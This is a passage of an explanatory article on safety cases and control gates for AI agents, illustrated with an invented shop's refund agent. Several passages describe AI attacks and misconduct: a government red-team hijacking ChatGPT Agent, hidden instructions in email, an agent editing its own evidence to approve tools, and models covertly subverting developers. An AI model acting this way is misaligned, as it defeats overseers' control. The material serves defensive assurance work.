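| Eligibility | This version of the component may do this task | The developer has replaced the model with an untested version |
| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline | A large refund needs approval at 3 am and nobody is on duty |
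| Resolution | No earlier failure on the same path remains open | The payment service timed out, so the refund may already have gone through |

Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. A check that crashes returns "unknown", which blocks the action just as "fail" does. If a gate doesn't pass, the software may retry the step a limited number of times, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop, depending on the gate.

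An approval covers the exact versions of the context, rules, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If any of them changes before the action, the approval is void. For example, a refund approval at the shop would lapse if the customer's bank details changed before the payment. The approval would still be valid if the reviewer went home after giving it, because the contract checks staffing when it requests a review, not after the decision.

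The rule that every gate must pass is an alternative to adding up risk scores. A scoring rule multiplies each risk signal *m<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, adds the results and blocks the action if the total reaches a threshold τ:

block if Σ *w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* ≥ τ

When a rule relies on a weighted sum of signals, good results on two can make up for a bad result on a third. Zabolotnii found such a rule in a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message judged 85% likely to be asking for someone's login details scores only 0.38 and gets through.

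### What the experiments found

Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a planted fault, such as a hidden password or a write outside the permitted folder, and the rest were harmless. Of the 87 faulty cases, 63 called for a block and 24 for human review.

With the vendor's threshold of 0.6 and example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the scoring rule admitted 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. No single signal could reach the threshold. The seven cases it blocked each set off two signals, which together scored 0.70. The gate rule admitted none of the 63. It initially admitted seven of the 24 review cases, and Zabolotnii then revised the detectors until it admitted none, so the final count of zero was measured on the same cases used to revise the detectors.

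The scoring rule did just as well as the gates once Zabolotnii lowered its threshold. Suppose that both rules use the same yes-or-no signals, the weights and the threshold are positive, and each signal sometimes fires alone. The two rules then agree on every case exactly when the threshold does not exceed the smallest weight:

τ ≤ min *w<sub>i</sub>*

At or below that level, any signal can block an action by itself, as a failed gate does. Above it, at least one signal has too little weight to block an action alone, so the scoring rule allows actions when only that signal fires. The advantage of gates is therefore that they have no weights to set badly. The equivalence does not hold for signals that vary by degree, such as a model's estimate of risk.

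Neither rule can respond to a fault that no detector finds. Zabolotnii had GPT-5.5 write another 124 cases without seeing the gates' code, the earlier cases or any results. The gate rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty ones, and the best scoring rule admitted the same 35. Two were errors in the test setup, 11 contained obviously fake passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six were of a kind that the detectors did not claim to cover. That leaves 16 misses out of 62 cases within the detectors' stated scope, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

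These misses also show the limit of blocking on "unknown". A gate returns "unknown" only when a check exists but gives no answer, so this rule doesn't catch problems that nobody has written a check for. Refusing tools that are not on an approved list blocks a new bank-details tool, but not a new way of misusing the email tool.

A smaller set of 18 scripted sequences tested changes during a task. The full contract produced the intended result in all 18, while a version that ignored changes to context or policy after an approval did so in 13. In a later test with 72 attempted actions, the contract matched the verdicts of two language-model judges every time, but so did a separately written system with the same features.

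All of these cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii had designed both the gates and the first set of tests. The results show that someone can build the contract and explain when it differs from a score, but not that it makes a working agent safer.

### What it costs to stop

Zabolotnii did not measure the delays, queues or lost service that refusals cause, and warns that blocking by default can itself do harm. In medicine, it could delay treatment. At the shop, it mostly affects customers waiting for money, which is loss L3.

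Requiring every action to pass every gate also increases false alarms. If each of six gates wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly block about 0.6% of actions. At 4,000 actions a day, that delays a reply or refund for about 24 customers.

Trivial changes can also stop the agent, such as when a provider corrects a spelling mistake in a tool description. *EA-Graph* (2026) offers a partial remedy for coding agents. It stores a digital fingerprint of the exact passage that each recorded fact depends on, so an edit elsewhere in the same file has no effect. If the passage changes, the software does not answer questions that rely on the fact, and it lists what needs rebuilding. The shop could fingerprint each tool in the same way, but only if it hides unused tools from the model, because a change to one tool's description may affect how the model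 uses another.

Restricting the agent often shifts work to staff. If people had to approve all 3,700 daily replies after a model update, at one minute each (an invented figure), the work would take about 62 hours a day, or eight full-time employees. Approving all 300 refunds at three minutes each would take 15 hours, which two people could manage. Under the contract, if nobody can complete a review in time, the agent waits or stops, and nothing is approved automatically. A shop without spare staff should therefore plan a restriction that needs no reviewers, such as letting the agent answer only questions about opening hours and delivery times.

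After several false alarms, somebody will probably suggest raising a threshold. Zabolotnii's result shows why even a small increase can matter. Suppose the shop used a risk score with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.25. If it raised the threshold to 0.30, the signal with a weight of 0.25 could never block an action alone, and the shop might not realise it had lost one of its three independent checks.

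Separate gates remove that trap, but staff under pressure can still loosen a gate's rule or declare that it does not apply. Under the contract, they can leave out a gate only if the policy records the scope of the exception and the reason for it. The shop can treat a new threshold like any other change and test it on the planted failures before adopting it. Someone other than the manager whose team handles the alarms should make the decision. If most of the alarms come from one badly designed check, improving that check will reduce them without letting more failures through.

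### Recording what a change invalidated

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (October 2026) proposed that assurance arguments for agents should track invalidation events, the points at which earlier evidence, assumptions or approvals stop applying. The developer would also keep a register of residual unknowns, which lists what nobody has tested or explained. Each unknown would have an owner and a link to the claim it affects, and could lead to more testing or narrower powers for the agent. It could also have an expiry date, because an unknown that is tolerable during an emergency may not be tolerable for a year.

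The shop's record of the new payment tool might read as follows (all details invented):

- **Event:** The payment provider added a tool that changes bank details. The shop found it at 02:14.
- **Invalidated:** The tests for C1 and C3, the gate tests for C2, and the reversal procedure for C4.
- **Restriction:** The agent cannot see or call the new tool.
- **Unknown:** Whether the provider also changed how refunds work.
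- **Owner and expiry:** The engineer on duty must settle the unknown with test refunds by 03:00, or the agent stops issuing refunds.

Dykstra suggests two ways to test such a system. Evidence linkage is whether somebody can trace each claim behind an action to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is the time between a change and when the system detects that earlier evidence no longer applies. The shop's latency for new tools is close to zero, because the first session that would show the model a new tool also triggers the alert. If a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't, the latency depends on how often the shop makes test calls. With one test call a day, the agent could issue up to 300 refunds before anybody knew about the change.

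An auditor can measure the latency by deliberately making a harmless change, such as adding a dummy tool to a test copy of the payment server, and recording whether the software finds the tool, identifies the right claims and restricts the agent. Dykstra also advises against letting an agent control the evidence about its own actions. An agent that could edit the saved tool list could approve its own new tools.

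These proposals are still general. Dykstra acknowledges that the mechanisms for detecting invalidation, identifying the affected claims and starting a review remain "largely unspecified". Kelly and McDermid's tracing rules fill part of this gap, but an engineer must still judge each possible effect. The shop can manage that for 20 changes a year. A company whose agent used 100 connectors, each changing twice a year, would have about four changes to assess every week from the connectors alone.

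## Who reviews a safety case and whether the method works

Any judgement in a safety case can be wrong, from the choice of hazards to a decision that an update has no impact, and the person who made it is less likely than others to notice the mistake. Safety-critical industries therefore divide the work among an author who builds the case, a reviewer who looks for faults in it, and a decision-maker who is accountable for the result.

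### Author, reviewer and decision-maker

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the organisation that builds the system writes the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. No such authority examines the invented shop's agent, so the shop has to create some independence itself. The engineer who set up the agent can write the case, someone from outside the project can review it, and the managing director can decide whether to accept it. The reviewer should not be the consultant who sold the shop the agent or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch.

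The reviewer reports faults in the safety case but does not decide whether to launch the agent. Whoever accepts the risk should also be able to spend money to reduce it or choose not to use the agent.

The GSN standard sets out a review in four steps, each harder than the one before. Here they are for the shop's goal G1, that no refund above the limit goes out without approval:

1. The reviewer traces each claim to its evidence. G1 rests on a configuration record, a gate test report and the assumption that only staff can create approvals.
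2. The reviewer looks for errors of form, such as a circular argument, a claim with nothing beneath it, or evidence with no clear purpose.
3. The reviewer checks that the wording is complete and has only one meaning. The shop has defined "limit" and "approval", but a reader might ask whether "refund" includes a goodwill payment.
4. The reviewer asks whether the evidence and assumptions are enough to establish the claim, and looks for defeaters.

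The standard lists several qualities to consider in the last step. One is coverage, which fails here because of the ten refunds of £90. Another is directness. A failed attempt to pay without the gate tests the claim directly, whereas a configuration record shows which software is supposed to hold the payment credentials. The reviewer also asks whether the pieces of evidence depend on each other. If one engineer wrote both the gate and its tests, a misreading of the refund policy would affect both.

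Reviewers usually know less about the system than the safety case's author assumes. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer who has to search that much material for the argument may have little energy left to criticise it, and may comment only on the presentation. The shop's case should be short enough to read in an afternoon, and its reviewer should have a test copy of the gate to attack.

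### Arguing for the answer the author wants

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results in its favour. She pointed out that engineers already try to build safe systems, so a safety analysis is most useful when analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

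Two later methods, eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0, partly address her objection by making the search for defeaters part of the work. They address it only weakly if the author does all the searching.

The worst known example of a safety case that hid danger is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the fleet's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work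 as paperwork.

The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it signed off the work without checking it properly. Appointing a reviewer is therefore not enough, and the decision-maker should also ask what the reviewer tried to break and what happened. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the aircraft write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer is already known.

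David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, has made a similar complaint about AI companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, because the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, requiring another document would change little.

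Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should gather evidence about how risky a system is instead of arguing that it is safe. Suppose the shop's agent makes one unapproved send in 200,000 simulated actions. An author who wants to establish C1 can report a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, well within the limit of one. A neutral investigator would add that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.4.

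Greenblatt's approach removes the temptation to stop at the first figure, but someone still has to argue that tests with simulated customers are evidence about real ones. The shop can get much of the same benefit by fixing the standard of proof before the tests, as Huang's acceptance contracts do. C1's contract requires the upper bound to be within the limit, so this result does not establish C1, even if the author would prefer to say it does.

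### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson also objected that supporters had offered little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods. The evidence is still thin, and it is hard to strengthen because regulators usually introduced safety cases together with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, the British offshore industry got a new regulator, new rules on emergency valves and new management systems within a few years, so nobody can credit a later fall in accidents to safety cases alone.

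Disasters are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. The Health and Safety Executive published its interim evaluation of the offshore regulations in 1995, three years after they became law. Suppose that without the regulations, a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen once every 20 years on average (an invented figure). The chance of three years without one would be about 86% if the regulations had no effect and about 93% if they halved the risk, so three such years would be almost no evidence that the regulations worked. Comparing industries does not help much either. Aviation does not use safety cases, but it differs from oil production in too many other ways.

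Enough companies use AI agents to make a randomised trial of safety cases possible in principle. If 4% of such companies had a serious incident each year and safety cases cut that to 2% (also invented figures), researchers would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also need a measure that does not depend on the companies' own monitoring, because a company that writes a safety case may watch its agent more closely, record more incidents and so look less safe.

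A smaller experiment could test whether writing a safety case helps people notice problems, as it is supposed to. Researchers could give 60 teams the same agent with the same ten planted faults. A third of the teams would write a safety case, a third would write an ordinary test report, and a third would try to show that the agent is unsafe, as Leveson recommends. Comparing how many faults the teams in each group found would show whether writing a safety case helps and whether Leveson's approach does better, though it would not measure accidents.

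### What OpenAI reviews, and at which stage

AI companies have begun using safety cases without such evidence. OpenAI has described its use of them in some detail since July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes it as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complex behaviour.

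Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, a team submits a structured safety case before it starts a frontier training run. Several senior managers review it, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research managers responsible for the run are also responsible for the safety case and incident response, which count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

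Separate vetoes have the same advantage as separate gates, because one manager's enthusiasm cannot outweigh another's doubt. But all the managers work for a company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with a single level of management. In the same post, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

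By November, OpenAI had turned part of the aspiration into a technical requirement by introducing Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an instruction to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

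The shop could copy this design by tying each of the agent's conversations to an approved configuration. At 150 emails an hour, the agent would send one or two more messages during a 35-second delay. However, the link to a safety case shows only that somebody approved the case, not whether the case is good.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees, and external deployment to the public and other organisations. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. Once employees use a model, it may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Because of this wider access,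 OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-wide controls and live monitoring.

The post says that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. Similarly, the shop's reviewer advises and its managing director decides.

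Most of this does not concern agents that customers connect to their own services. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Control Room covers only OpenAI's internal research. The external stage of the November post comes closest, since it includes Codex, the coding agent that people run on their own computers. Even there, OpenAI reviews its own model and safeguards, without knowing the shop's refund limit or who can create an approval. Buhl and colleagues made the same distinction in 2024, excluding companies that build products on a frontier model from the "developers" who should write safety cases. A company that connects an agent to its own mail and payments therefore has to write its own case and find its own reviewer.

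### Outside assessors and their independence

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

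| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
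| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's task is close to a classical review because it starts from four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. If Apollo cannot independently confirm something an employee tells it, it may publish that information only if OpenAI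 formally attests to it.

These terms let a reader see that something is missing, but the reader cannot judge evidence that OpenAI has withheld. Transluce has the most direct connection to safety cases because its access includes OpenAI's safety case documents. However, it is examining the tests behind them and has no mandate to accept or reject a case.

The agreements fall short of a pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. The assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed call the terms a retreat from the pledge and say the terms make it easy to hide things. thezvi agrees that the pledge is unmet, calls the four choices good, and notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI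 follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, in support of its commitments under the White House Accord.

Goodfire may also have a financial conflict of interest. Its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work to thezvi, who cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But declining a sale of that size is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. The conflict would matter much more if the public had to rely on Goodfire's word that a model was safe, but for now Goodfire mainly helps researchers find faults in their models.

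Outside testers have found faults in agents that customers use, too. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, which could act on websites where its user had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the team at first thought useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a way to hijack the agent, and in about half of their attempts they took control of the computer it was using. The product has changed since then, but reviewers can still learn from how the team tested it, because someone who checked the software and the model separately would probably have dismissed both flaws.

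### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a good review achieves little if the decision-maker does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a finished safety case used to be reasonable evidence that the people who produced it understood their system. That is less true when they work in a hurry or when a language model writes the document, because a text can be coherent without anyone understanding it.

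In August 2026, they proposed that the decision-maker also write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about their own knowledge. Its top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. Four claims support it, about the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. If the last claim fails, it undermines the other three. For example, the shop's managing director might understand perfectly how the agent sends email but never have asked whether it needs to send any without a person reading it first.

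For each of the four subjects, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. For example, the managing director might have to predict what happens to C1 if the database provider rewrites a tool description. A good answer is that the earlier tests no longer support C1, although it may still be true. In other exercises, the person has to defend the case without help from software, or find the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument.

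Nobody can grasp every detail, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust, with reasons for the trust. It also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The shop's list might include these invented entries:

| Subject | How well the managing director understands it | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
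|---|---|---|---|
| How the payment service encrypts its messages | Only its purpose | No, the provider's guarantee is enough | Record the gap and go on |
| Why the test for C1 needs 300,000 actions | Partly | Yes, because a smaller test would be cheaper | Learn it, rely on a named expert, or delay the launch |
| How a hidden instruction could use the mail connector | Not at all | Yes | Do not launch yet |

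According to the statement, a decision-maker who has even a vague sense that a case is too neat should look for an awkward fact that somebody has left out. If they are still uneasy after the search, that unease becomes a defeater.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through the method for their fictional robot company and for the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a manager who understands the case from one who has rehearsed the answers. Signing the statement could also become a formality, which was the problem with the Nimrod case. Researchers could check the tests by giving managers a safety case with a planted flaw and seeing whether those with better scores are more likely to reject it.

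### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing is slow and needs expertise, so Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of it. They collected published, human-written GSN cases from medicine, the car industry and computing, and turned the diagrams into indented text. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed the cases. In each review, the model applied one of the four steps in the GSN standard and scored the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (too flawed to support certification).

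Yu and colleagues compared three prompts for the models. The first explained GSN and the review step. The second also told the model to name each problem, explain it and suggest a repair, and the third added one example of a human review. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the reviews.

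All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. A more lasting limitation is that Yu and colleagues rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness instead of measuring what share of the real faults each model found. A review can be coherent and informative and still miss the most important fault. Studies of machine-written defeaters have a related weakness, since human judges often disagreed about which ones were good.

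The shop could get a clearer answer by planting a different fault in each of 20 copies of its case. For example, it could delete the assumption that only staff can create approvals, or attach a test report from an older version of the gate. If a model found all 20 faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind would be below about 14% at 95% confidence. The shop would also have to count false alarms on an undamaged copy.

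A machine reviewer is probably most useful for the second step of the review, where it can search a long case for unsupported claims and circular arguments. The fourth step requires knowledge of the shop that may not be in the document. The shop's evidence includes hostile emails, so a model that reads the evidence as well as the argument is exposed to attack, and the shop should not let it approve anything. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attacks on assurance tools can themselves be a source of risk.

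### What the law requires

The laws that come closest to requiring a safety case apply to the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the company's account of how it meets these laws. It covers frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight.

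California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, but not to argue that a particular model is acceptably safe. The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes writing a report that justifies why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, effectively a safety case.

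The European rules also require continued attention after release. According to Blockport's summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This duty falls on the developer, not on a shop that connects the model to its mailbox.

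The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management and monitoring in use. These duties do not yet apply, and an agent that answers customers and pays refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

Data protection law affects the shop more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018 and was kept in British law, requires an organisation to test regularly whether its security measures work. If the agent sends one customer's data to another, the shop generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Records of the shop's tests and alerts would help it show that it had complied, although the law does not prescribe claims, defeaters or indicators.

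InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify those that OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
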